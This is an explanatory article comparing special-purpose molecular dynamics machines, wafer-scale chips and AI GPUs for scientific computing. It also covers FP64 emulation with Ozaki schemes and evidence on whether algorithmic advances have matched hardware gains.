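According to the 2014 paper, Anton 2 was 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine. That puts the fastest general-purpose machine at 0.47 microseconds a day (85 divided by 180), the same speed as the old cluster record. Either general machines had not improved on this benchmark in five years, or the comparison reused the 2009 figure. The first explanation is plausible, because Perez and colleagues collected record speeds back to 1964 and found no significant improvement on general hardware since 2010. The maximum stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second.

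Bond forces had become a bottleneck, so Anton 3's designers gave them a dedicated circuit, which handles about 90 per cent of that work according to Sussman's lecture notes, *Anton3 and more Molecular Dynamics*. They also split the pipelines into two kinds. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Anton 3 ASIC* that the number of atoms within a given distance grows as its cube, while the electrostatic force falls as its square. Most pairs are therefore far apart and each contributes little, so they need less precision. Close pairs go to a large pipeline with 23-bit arithmetic, and distant pairs go to small 14-bit pipelines, three of which fit in the area of a large one.

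Shaw and Moraes report in *Anton 3* (2021) that 512 chips simulate a million atoms at 100 microseconds of simulated time a day, over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available. The team took results for the other machines from sources published between 2015 and 2021 and from one unpublished benchmark of its own, so some were out of date. Even so, the hundredfold advantage remains, because GROMACS still takes at least 100 microseconds to compute each step on recent GPUs.

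The machine's lead is smaller between single chips. The Next Platform quotes one of Anton 3's designers as saying that its chip is around 20 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, when the GPU runs the laboratory's own software. Newer GPUs have probably narrowed that gap.

Anton 3 still seems to be the newest Anton machine. D. E. Shaw Research provides a 64-chip Anton 3 free to non-commercial researchers in the United States, and the machine began operating at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) in April 2025, according to PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*. The latest call for proposals, described in the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026), is also for time on Anton 3.

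### A wafer-scale chip matches Anton's step rate

The strongest recent challenge to special-purpose machines comes from processors that Cerebras, an American company, makes from whole silicon wafers and sells mainly for AI. Its WSE-2 measures 462 square centimetres, about a hundred times the area of an Anton 3 chip, and has 850,000 programmable cores. Each core has 48 kilobytes of memory that it can read in one clock cycle, and data take one more cycle to reach a neighbouring core.

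Santos, Moore and colleagues (2024) first used the wafer for molecular dynamics in *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*. They simulated 800,000 tantalum atoms, with one core for each atom, at about 700,000 steps per second. Sandia Lab News (2024) reported a 457-fold speedup over Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer.

Perez and colleagues, largely the same team, then divided the work on each atom among several cores. With four cores per atom, the wafer reached 1.144 million steps per second on 200,000 atoms, the highest rate reported on any machine at the time. Using four cores per atom instead of one made the simulation 63 per cent faster, but adding a fifth slowed it down.

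Cerebras (2024) announced this as 748 times the speed of Frontier. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Frontier's size doesn't help with this problem. In the team's tests, Frontier reached its highest step rate on small systems running on half of one GPU, with no communication between chips. The factor of 748 therefore reflects little of what the machine's other 37,000 or so GPUs can do. General hardware has also run tiny systems faster than Frontier did in these tests. In the historical list, a gaming GPU from 2016 reaches 35,400 steps per second on 512 atoms of a simple fluid, about a thirtieth of the wafer's rate.

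Cerebras also says that its system outperforms Anton 3 by 20 per cent and uses 7 per cent of the power. Perez and colleagues list speeds that put the lead at 17 per cent. The power claim is much weaker, because it assumes a 512-chip Anton drawing 400 kilowatts, while the Anton speed in that list comes from a run on 64 chips. An eighth of the chips would draw about 50 kilowatts, so the wafer system, at 7 per cent of 400 kilowatts, or 28, would use a little over half of Anton's power. The 64 Anton processors alone, at 360 watts each, draw 23 kilowatts, the same as the wafer alone.

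The two machines also simulated very different things. The protein's neighbour count in this table assumes the density of the DHFR benchmark and Anton 1's 13-ångström cutoff.

| | Anton 3 | WSE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | protein in water | tantalum |
| Atoms | about 24,000 | 200,000 |
| Steps per second | 980,000 | 1,144,000 |
| Time covered by one step (fs) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Simulated time per day (µs) | about 212 | about 99 |
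| Neighbours per atom | about 900 | 14 |
| Long-range electrostatics | yes | no |

An atom in a metal interacts only with others within a few atomic spacings. Tantalum needs especially little computation because each atom has only 14 neighbours. Tungsten has 59 in the same tests, and the wafer's best rate for it was 503,000 steps per second, less than half the record. Under the table's assumptions, the protein simulation involves about ten million pairs per step and the tantalum simulation 1.4 million, even though the tantalum has eight times as many atoms.

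Long-range electrostatics would be harder still for the wafer. The tantalum calculation sends data only to nearby cores, but a Fourier transform combines data from the whole system. The cores form a square of about 920 by 920, so a signal needs at least 920 cycles to cross it, more than the 743 cycles each step took in the record run. A smaller simulation would use a smaller patch, and the program could compute the long-range part only every few steps, as Anton's does. Perez and colleagues expect the wafer to compute such forces efficiently, but had not yet shown this when they wrote.

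The comparison does not entirely favour Anton, because the standard force model for metals needs two rounds of communication per step, while the pair forces in a protein need one. The team says these differences make a detailed comparison difficult. The record still shows that a programmable chip can take a million steps a second on a real problem in materials science. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Advanced Memory Technology program kicks off round three with Cerebras* describes further joint work on memory and computing.

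The wafer's main advantage is that it is programmable. Anton's pipelines can take new force tables, but D. E. Shaw Research conceded in 2008 that they can't handle some changes to the form of the equations. Simulations of metals need a different form, and so do many of the learned force models that chemists now use. Perez and colleagues argue that this rigidity is why Anton has had spectacular successes with proteins but little influence on the rest of the field.

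### Where the speed comes from

The wafer has no hard-wired force pipelines, yet its step rate is close to Anton 3's. Both machines keep the atoms' data in memory next to the arithmetic units and move small messages between neighbours in tens of nanoseconds or less. These two features probably account for most of the speed of a single simulation. Hard-wiring still matters for proteins, where each atom has far more neighbours, and it saves energy and chip area.

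Adding more GPUs can't match Anton 3's speed. Starting a task on a GPU takes longer than a whole step on Anton 3, and each extra GPU adds messages to every step. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2025) reports a test in which three NVIDIA H100 GPUs, linked by NVIDIA's fastest connection, simulated 18.9 nanoseconds a day. Adding a fourth GPU raised this to 21.1, a 12 per cent gain in speed from a third more hardware.

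CPUs run into a similar limit. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on 12,000 nodes, or slightly less than one atom per core. Adding more nodes would speed the simulation up a little further but leave more and more cores idle.

A laboratory that wants a thousand short simulations has much less use for low latency. It benefits mainly from the roughly 20-fold advantage per chip, which it must weigh against the price of a chip that isn't mass-produced. That advantage is vulnerable to the same competition that ended GRAPE's, because GPUs gain arithmetic speed with every generation. Latency improves much more slowly. In the seven years between Anton 2 and Anton 3, pair calculations per chip rose 24-fold, while the delay between neighbouring chips fell only from 99 to 55 nanoseconds.

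## The case for running science on chips designed for AI

Few laboratories can pay for a custom chip, but any of them can buy the GPUs that manufacturers now design for AI. Dongarra and colleagues argue that science has to adapt to this hardware because it no longer has the money to influence its design. Supercomputing centres used to influence chip designers by ordering the first and largest examples of a new machine. AI companies now place far bigger orders, and vendors have little reason to optimise a chip for a small group of scientific customers. Dongarra and colleagues compare this with earlier changes in hardware, and say that researchers suffered when they clung to vector supercomputers or refused to rewrite their programs to pass messages between the processors of a cluster.

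They don't advise laboratories simply to buy whatever AI companies buy. Their paper sets out seven maxims:

- Simulation and AI are now equal partners in scientific computing.
- Energy and data movement are scarcer than arithmetic.
- Benchmarks reflect the machines that vendors already build, and rarely change them.
- Designers should start from a scientist's whole workflow and choose the parts afterwards.
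- Research needs large prototypes, some of which will fail.
- Curated data and trained models are lasting assets.
- Governments and companies need new kinds of partnership.

The authors propose spending tens of millions of dollars on prototypes, and they want a national programme to cut the energy per validated result to about a hundredth. Meanwhile, they want scientists to rewrite their methods for the chips on sale. They acknowledge that this plan is weaker because much of the best AI hardware isn't on sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres, and often only their own teams and a few partners can use the newest and largest clusters.

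### FP64 on four generations of chips

The table's H200 figures come from Dongarra and colleagues. The rest come from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). The B200 and B300 bandwidths are rounded. Speeds are peaks in trillions of operations per second. INT8 is a format for 8-bit whole numbers.

| | H200 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
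|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| FP64, ordinary units | 33.5 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| FP64, matrix units | 67 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |
| FP16, matrix units | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| INT8, matrix units | 1,979 | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Dongarra and colleagues date the H200 to 2022, but that is the year of the H100, the first chip of the same generation. Between the H200 and Rubin, FP64 speed stayed flat on the ordinary units and halved on the matrix units, while FP16 speed quadrupled and bandwidth rose 4.6-fold. The B300 is the extreme case. NVIDIA sacrificed FP64 speed on that chip to raise its speed in a 4-bit format by more than half.

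The gap between FP16 and FP64 speed widened more recently than some published figures suggest. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) gives the ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed on matrix units as 16 for NVIDIA's A100 (2020), 29.5 for the H100 (2022) and 125 for the GB200 (2024). The last two figures appear to include a feature that doubles the speed for matrices with many zeros, although Mukunoki describes them as excluding it. Without that feature, the ratios are 16, 15 and 62, so FP64 kept pace with FP16 until the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The ratio is about 1,900 for the B300 and 120 for Rubin.

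FP64 performance has not declined everywhere. According to heise online's *Back to basics*, AMD's MI355X reaches 78.6 trillion FP64 operations per second, and AMD expected more than 200 trillion from the MI430X, its successor for scientific computing. AMD has since raised that figure to 288 trillion.

### A grid code on each chip

A typical grid update does at most about 0.5 operations per byte, so by the roofline formula, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second can supply data for at most about 4 trillion operations per second. The next table applies the same calculation to each chip, using the MI430X bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second from *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026). The B300's FP64 speed is between 1.2 and 1.4 trillion operations per second, depending on the version.

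| | Memory can feed (10¹² operations/s) | FP64 units can do | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.4 | 33.5 | 2.4 |
| B200 | 4 | 37 | 4 |
| B300 | 4 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
| Rubin | 11 | 33 | 11 |
| MI430X | 11.7 | 288 | 11.7 |

On every chip but the B300, the code uses only a small part of the FP64 peak. A weather centre that moved from the H200 to Rubin could therefore run its grid updates up to 4.6 times faster per chip, although FP64 speed hasn't improved. Bandwidth has also grown much faster over these three years than in 2010–23, when Epoch AI found that it doubled every four years. Dongarra and colleagues point out that AI systems also have too little bandwidth, so AI companies are paying for an improvement that grid codes need.

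The B300 has so little FP64 hardware that arithmetic limits even a grid code, which would run about half as fast as it does on the older H200. The MI430X has almost nine times Rubin's FP64 speed but would run the grid update only 6 per cent faster than Rubin. Extra FP64 units help only programs that do more arithmetic per byte of data moved, and many of those programs mainly multiply matrices. They can get accurate answers from low-precision hardware in two ways.

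### Mixed precision

A mixed-precision method does most of its arithmetic in a fast format and uses FP64 only where accuracy depends on it. The classic example is iterative refinement, which solves a system of n linear equations, Ax = b, in four steps:

1. Factorise the matrix A in low precision, which takes about ⅔n³ operations, and use the factors to get a rough solution x.
2. Compute the remaining error, b − Ax, in FP64, which takes about 2n² operations.
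3. Use the low-precision factors again to find a correction, and add it to x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error is small enough.

With 10,000 equations, the factorisation takes 670 billion operations and each FP64 check takes 0.2 billion. The number of repeats depends on how strongly the equations amplify small errors. FP16 rounds a number by up to about 0.05 per cent. If the equations amplify errors 100 times, each repeat leaves roughly 5 per cent of the previous error, and about 12 repeats give full FP64 accuracy. If they amplify errors 10,000 times, the basic method doesn't converge, and the programmer needs a more elaborate version or a more precise format.

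The mixed-precision test that favours El Capitan over LineShine uses this kind of refinement. Dongarra and colleagues expect future solvers to divide their work among FP64, FP32, BF16, FP8 and integer formats. But a specialist has to work out which steps of each method can safely use fewer digits, and many scientific teams lack the staff. Dongarra and colleagues concede that much scientific software is still effectively tied to older ideas of how computers work.

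### How FP64 emulation works

Emulation is less work for the programmer. A library takes two FP64 matrices, multiplies them on low-precision units and returns a result about as accurate as FP64 hardware would give. The two main schemes are named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki.

Suppose a machine can multiply only one-digit numbers, though it can add longer ones, and someone wants 17 × 23. Ozaki I splits each number into short pieces, or slices, and multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other:

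$$17 \times 23 = 100\,(1\times2) + 10\,(1\times3) + 10\,(7\times2) + (7\times3) = 391$$

That takes four small multiplications. With s slices per number, it takes s² multiplications, or s(s + 1)/2 if the program skips products too small to matter.

Ozaki II uses remainders instead. Dividing 17 by 7, 8 and 9 leaves 3, 1 and 8, and dividing 23 by the same numbers leaves 2, 7 and 5. The machine multiplies the matching pairs to get 6, 7 and 40, and reduces the 40 to its own remainder after division by 9, which is 4. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that only one number from 0 to 503 leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4, because 7, 8 and 9 share no factors and their product is 504. To find it, the program adds fixed multiples of the three remainders:

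$$288 \times 6 + 441 \times 7 + 280 \times 4 = 5935 = 11 \times 504 + 391$$

Ozaki II needed three small multiplications instead of four. The saving grows with the length of the numbers, because doubling that length roughly doubles the number of remainders but quadruples the number of pairs of slices.

In the real method, each slice or set of remainders is a whole matrix, and the low-precision units multiply these matrices without rounding. Rounding happens earlier, when the program scales each row of one matrix and each column of the other by a power of two and truncates the entries to whole numbers. All the entries in a row therefore share one scale, whereas in FP64 each number has its own exponent. If a row contains both very large and very small numbers, the small ones lose digits unless the program uses more slices or remainders.

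The choice of low-precision format matters as well. Uchino and colleagues count the low-precision multiplications needed to match FP64:

| | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ozaki I | 28 | 66 to 121 |
| Ozaki II | 15 | 37 |

The INT8 figure for Ozaki I assumes seven slices. INT8 suits both methods because the pieces are whole numbers. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent that emulation doesn't need, and it can't represent every whole number beyond ±16. With FP8, the program therefore has to split each remainder again and do three multiplications per remainder. But NVIDIA cut INT8 speed thirtyfold on the B300 and restored little of it on Rubin, so Uchino and colleagues developed the FP8 version for those chips.

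### Measured speeds

The B200 results below come from the same paper. The GB200 results come from a conference talk by Uchino, Ma and colleagues, in *Emulation of Complex Matrix Multiplication based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*. Both chips peak at about 40 trillion operations per second in native FP64, which runs on dedicated hardware.

| Chip | Method | Best speed (10¹² operations/s) | Best speedup over native FP64 |
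|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Ozaki II, INT8 | 138 | 3.9 |
| B200 | Ozaki II, FP8 | 65 | 1.9 |
| GB200 | Ozaki I, NVIDIA's library | 93 | 2.4 |
| GB200 | Ozaki II, INT8 | 172 | 4.4 |
| GB200 | Ozaki II, INT8, complex numbers | over 200 | 5.6 |

These results are for large matrices. On the B200, when the output matrix had only 1,024 rows and columns, both versions of Ozaki II ran at between a tenth and seven tenths of native speed, because the conversions took more time than the faster multiplication saved. Chemistry codes that multiply many small blocks may therefore gain nothing.

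Emulation helps most on chips with weak FP64 hardware. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) reports that in NVIDIA's tests on the RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card adapted for servers, Ozaki II was 10 times as fast as native FP64 on the smallest matrices and 23 times as fast on the largest. On AMD's older MI300X, the GB200 team measured INT8 at only 11 times the speed of FP64. Ozaki II needs 15 INT8 multiplications, so it can gain little there.

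Uchino and colleagues did not test a B300, but they expect about the same FP8 result as on the B200, because the two chips have the same FP8 speed and bandwidth. That would be roughly 50 times the B300's native FP64 speed, mainly because the chip's FP64 units are so slow. The H200's matrix units have a peak of 67 trillion FP64 operations per second without emulation.

Two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns and their product occupy 6.4 gigabytes, and Ozaki II needs another 27 gigabytes for temporary data with INT8, or 55 with FP8. A program can reduce this by computing the result in smaller blocks. By the paper's formula, blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 lower the INT8 figure to about 3 gigabytes. In the paper's tests on the B200, multiplications of that size were still faster than native FP64, but a program that works in blocks has to convert the same inputs several times.

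Whether the accuracy is good enough depends on the application. The conference talk cites NVIDIA's report that it could find no application needing more than seven slices. The speakers still think native FP64 may be preferable for verified computing, where a program has to prove bounds on its own errors. Users of their library choose how many remainders to use. According to ServerNews, NVIDIA's library now selects between the two schemes automatically and, on Rubin, uses a new 12-bit whole-number format that suits both.

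### Matsuoka's claim for FP8

All these tests involve large dense matrices, which few grid codes use. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) argues more broadly that FP8 matrix units can do most of the arithmetic in nearly all the matrix-dominated calculations that scientific programs rely on, including many memory-bound ones. Native FP64 would then be only a fallback, for example when the numbers in a row cover too wide a range. Matsuoka directs the supercomputing centre at RIKEN, where two of Ozaki II's developers also work.

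Matsuoka proposes a way to emulate FP64 in memory-bound code without increasing memory traffic. The program loads each FP64 number once, splits it into FP8 pieces on the chip, does the multiplications there and writes back only the finished result. If it kept the pieces in main memory, they would take up about 3.8 times as much space as the originals. The extra arithmetic runs on units that would otherwise be idle.

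His model extends the roofline with four costs: the extra multiplications, any extra memory traffic, the time to recombine the results and the time to convert the inputs. The first sets a ceiling. With 12 remainders there are 37 multiplications, so the fastest possible emulated speed is

$$\frac{\text{FP8 peak}}{37}$$

or 135 trillion operations per second on the B300 and 473 trillion on Rubin. Even the lower figure is far above the 4 trillion that the B300's memory can feed to a grid update. In the best case, emulation would therefore raise that update from 1.3 trillion to 4 trillion.

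The best case requires that the pieces fit in the chip's small internal memory, that the conversions overlap with other work, and that the results are accurate enough. Early versions of the paper left out the overhead of converting the inputs. Matsuoka added it to the model after three reviewers at NVIDIA, Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday, pointed out the omission. The reviewers deserve some credit, since their correction weakened a claim that helps sell their employer's chips.

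The correction changed several results. A program that multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector uses each matrix entry only once, so it can't spread the work of converting that entry over many multiplications. Matsuoka now assigns this operation to the native FP64 units until someone finds a conversion that takes less work. Large dense multiplications reach only about half the ceiling, or 235 trillion operations per second on Rubin. A separate update, by contrast, raised Rubin's FP8 speed from the 4,000 trillion operations per second Matsuoka had assumed to NVIDIA's official figure of 17,500 trillion.

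Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which molecular dynamics depends on, are the other main exception. For a grid with 1,024 points in each direction, the modelled run time on a B300 is 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. The transform would still run 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as with the chip's native FP64. Matsuoka thinks modest hardware changes, such as restoring the B200's INT8 units, would close most of the gap to the memory limit.

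All of these B300 and Rubin speeds are calculated, and Matsuoka has promised measurements in a later part. Tests on the B200 partly check his formula, which gives that chip a ceiling of 122 trillion operations per second. Uchino and colleagues measured 65 trillion, or 53 per cent of that ceiling, partly because the FP8 units sustained only about 3,000 trillion operations per second out of a peak of 4,500 trillion. Their program also kept the pieces in main memory, so it didn't test the on-chip method that Matsuoka's case for memory-bound codes depends on.

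That part of his case matters mainly for the B300 and any later chips like it. On Rubin, emulation could save almost no time on either a grid update or the Fourier transform above. Rubin's native units can do 33 trillion FP64 operations per second, three times as many as its memory can supply with data during a grid update. The Fourier transform needs about 160 billion operations by the usual count, which would take 4.9 milliseconds at Rubin's FP64 peak, and moving the data takes 4.7 milliseconds.

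### The dispute between NVIDIA and AMD

AMD criticised emulation at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026, claiming that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10 per cent of scientific and engineering workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). AMD has an interest in this argument because it is promoting the MI430X on its native FP64. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, because it has sold chips with little FP64 and put emulation into its software. RIKEN isn't neutral either, since it is developing FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, with NVIDIA.

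The memory claim is reasonable for a simple implementation, though it understates the worst cases. For the 16,384-row matrices above, total memory use rises about fivefold with INT8 and more than ninefold with FP8. Programmers can limit the INT8 increase to about 50% by working in blocks.

The 10 per cent figure may well be right, since large dense multiplications dominate only a minority of scientific programs. But the other 90 per cent don't necessarily need more FP64 hardware. A memory-bound grid code, for example, can't benefit from either emulation or the MI430X's extra FP64 units. The figure is also a share of workloads rather than of computing time, and a few quantum chemistry codes can keep a large machine busy.

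In a white paper, AMD makes a weaker argument, that rounding errors in FP32 or BF16 can build up and spoil a climate model. This objection applies to calculations that use fewer digits throughout, whereas emulation is meant to return results with FP64 accuracy. Even for such calculations the warning is too general, because ten mantissa bits were enough for some of the physics in the weather experiments.

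For large dense matrices, the two companies' own figures are close. NVIDIA lists 200 trillion operations per second for emulated FP64 multiplication on Rubin. AMD projects that the MI430X will reach about 66 per cent of its peak on HPL, or 190 trillion. Neither figure is an independent measurement, and Peddie notes that AMD's comes from engineering models and preliminary targets for the chip.

AMD's strongest case is for programs that do a fair amount of arithmetic per byte, need FP64 and can't turn their work into large matrix multiplications. Rubin's FP64 units limit a program's speed above 1.5 operations per byte, and the MI430X's do so above about 12. A program that does 6 operations per byte could run at 33 trillion operations per second on Rubin and 140 trillion on the MI430X, provided that code other than matrix multiplication can reach AMD's quoted peak. Some combustion codes, which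 calculate many chemical reactions in every cell, may fall into this range. Programs that multiply small matrices would benefit too. A laboratory will learn more about which chip suits its code by measuring the code's operations per byte than by reading either company's survey of workloads.

Buyers will have to wait for the chips that suit them best. The MI430X isn't due on sale until 2027, according to Amir's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (2026). NVIDIA has announced Rubin HPC for 2028. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) describes it as designed to speed up grid updates and sparse matrices, the work that emulation handles worst.

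NVIDIA expects much of the demand for Rubin HPC to come from AI agents that run simulations to test their ideas, and it is also offering the chip for commercial data analysis. The chip therefore doesn't clearly contradict the view that vendors won't design chips for science. If NVIDIA is right about the market for AI agents, demand from AI will have funded better simulation hardware too. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA has not yet disclosed the chip's FP64 speed or its memory bandwidth. Without the bandwidth figure, a group that runs a grid code can't estimate how much it would gain from the chip.

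## The case for putting better algorithms first

A better algorithm reduces the number of operations a calculation needs, so unlike a new chip, it speeds up calculations on computers a laboratory already owns. Many computational scientists argue that better algorithms have reduced the computing time simulations need at least as much as better hardware has. Their standard example is Poisson's equation.

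### Poisson's equation

Many scientific codes have to solve Poisson's equation, which gives the electric potential produced by a set of charges, the gravitational field of a galaxy and the pressure in many fluid simulations. On a cubic grid with N points in each direction, the program has N³ unknowns, one at each point, and a linear equation for each that links it to the values at the six neighbouring points.

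Banded elimination removes the unknowns one at a time, as in school algebra, but skips matrix entries known to be zero. If the program numbers the points layer by layer, a point's neighbour in the next layer is N² places further on, so the entries that can be nonzero lie in a band about N² wide. Removing one unknown changes about N² × N² entries, so removing all N³ unknowns takes about N⁷ operations.

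Multigrid needs only about N³ operations. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the value at each point to fit its neighbours. This quickly removes errors that vary sharply from one point to the next but barely reduces smooth ones. The program therefore transfers the remaining error to a grid with half as many points in each direction, where it varies more sharply between neighbouring points, and repeats the process on coarser and coarser grids before carrying the corrections back. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the last, so all the coarse grids together add only about a seventh to the work on the finest.

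The saving is a factor of N⁴. At N = 64 that is 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. In the conference talk *Petaflop/s, seriously*, Keyes (2007) pointed out that such a factor turns six months of computing into one second. He also noted that the two methods were about 36 years apart, long enough for hardware speed to double 24 times at one doubling every 18 months. On a larger grid, with N = 1,024, the factor is about a trillion.

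The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004) puts the gain from better algorithms at a factor of more than a million over four decades, and adds that this gain usually multiplies the gain from hardware. The 64-point comparison seems to come from the report's first volume. Keyes, in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, traces the report to a workshop held in June 2003, and the second volume is dated September 2004.

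A good algorithm also makes faster hardware more useful. The running time of banded elimination grows as N⁷, so a machine 128 times as fast can only double N in the same time. With multigrid, the same machine can make N five times as large.

### How the gain was spread over time

Keyes lists two other methods between elimination and multigrid. This table adds the number of operations at N = 64, ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2.

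| Method | Year | Operations | At N = 64 | Gain over previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | 1947 | N⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² | |
| Successive over-relaxation | 1950 | N⁴ log N | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 44,000 |
| Conjugate gradients | 1971 | N³·⁵ log N | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 8 |
| Full multigrid | 1984 | N³ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 48 |

Most of the algorithmic gain came between 1947 and 1950. From 1950 to 1984 algorithms contributed a factor of only 384, while hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have improved nearly 7 million-fold. The equal gains from algorithms and hardware therefore depend on starting the comparison in 1947 and on the 18-month doubling time. At the two-year rate usually given for Moore's law, 36 years bring 18 doublings, or a factor of about 260,000.

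The table also omits solvers based on the fast Fourier transform, which date from the 1960s and need only about N³ log N operations on a regular grid. Most of the gain after 1950 was therefore available well before 1984. No later method can improve on multigrid's exponent, because a program has to do at least one operation for each of the N³ values it computes.

Counting operations also exaggerates the saving in money. Elimination resembles the dense test on which LineShine reaches 80 per cent of its peak speed, and multigrid resembles the sparse test on which it reaches 0.8 per cent. If those fractions applied here, the saving in machine time at N = 64 would be about 170,000-fold instead of 16.8 million-fold. If multigrid also needed 100 operations per point, where the table assumes one, the saving would drop to about 1,700-fold. These corrections matter less on bigger grids. At N = 1,024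 the saving would still be about 100 million-fold after both.

So the example shows that a good algorithm can be worth decades of hardware progress, but not that algorithms in general improve as fast as hardware.

### The 2010 claim by US presidential advisers

That broader claim is often traced to *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report said that in many areas algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Its evidence came from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimisation, and concerned a single production-planning problem.

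A linear program asks for the best plan within a set of linear limits, such as the supply of labour and materials. Grötschel estimated that one such problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 with the computers and methods of the time. In 2003 it took about a minute, a 43 million-fold improvement. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. Processors had doubled in speed every 18 months and algorithms roughly every year.

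Later retellings tend to omit that PCAST presented this as just one example. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that linear solvers may not be representative of algorithms in general. The example also came to attention only after experts knew how well it had turned out.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) helps show how much this kind of selection matters. One of its domains is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In competitions that reused some problems from year to year, solvers' performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Surveys that chose their problems retrospectively showed much faster progress. Even in the competitions, gains varied widely from problem to problem.

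### Grace's six domains

Grace also looked at chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. Overall, she estimates that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. This is a much more modest claim than PCAST's, but it still makes algorithms a major source of progress.

For physics simulations, Grace attributes roughly half of the improvement to hardware. This is her most relevant estimate for scientific computing but one of her weakest, because the people who compiled the underlying examples picked them to show gains from software. She names the energy department's report, which made a case for more funding, as one whose authors may have wanted to highlight fast-improving algorithms.

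### Sherry and Thompson's survey

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid hand-picked examples by taking the problems discussed in 57 textbooks. They used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the algorithms for each problem, and grouped them into 113 "families", one per problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, for example from n² to n log n.

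Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with one whose running time grew as a power of n. Faster hardware can't substitute for that kind of change, because if each extra item doubles the running time, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items.

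For the rest, the result depends heavily on problem size. The comparison is between each family's average yearly gain and that of a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size, n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only for problems where n exceeds about a trillion. The global weather model with 1.25 km cells has about 30 billion cells, so large simulations are in the range where algorithms have mattered most, while a protein simulation with 100,000 atoms is below that range.

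The survey covers only exact algorithms, an important limitation for scientific computing, where most solvers are approximate. Multigrid, for instance, stops when the error is small enough. The survey would also miss much of the progress in linear programming, where programmers made old methods far faster in practice without changing their worst-case growth. It is better evidence of how uneven algorithmic progress is than of how fast any particular simulation code has improved.

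It also ignores constant factors, as the Poisson comparison does. To check whether this was misleading, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families. They found no general tendency for constants to grow as exponents fell. But they warn that the remaining families may be different, since complicated algorithms may have larger constants as well as steps that are harder to count. For example, they knew of no working implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for fast matrix multiplication, or of its successors, because the constants are so large.

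### A lower exponent found by AI

An algorithm published in October 2026 is an extreme case of the same problem. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two nodes of a network. The textbook method, from 1962, takes about n³ steps for n nodes. Decades of work had sped it up by less than any fixed power of n, and many theorists assumed that a speedup by a fixed power was impossible.

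*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption with an algorithm that takes about n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵ steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and verified the main results with a proof checker. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm. Its key step computes only a chosen set of entries in the product of two long, thin matrices.

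As mathematics this is a major result, but as a way to save computer time it is worth almost nothing so far. Ignoring constants, the ratio between the old and new step counts is

$$\frac{n^3}{n^{2.9995}} = n^{0.0005}$$

For a million nodes the ratio is 1.007, so the work falls by about 0.7 per cent. The work would halve only in a network of 2²⁰⁰⁰ nodes, a number with more than 600 digits. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also call the algorithm's constants "enormous" and describe it as potentially impractical in its current form.

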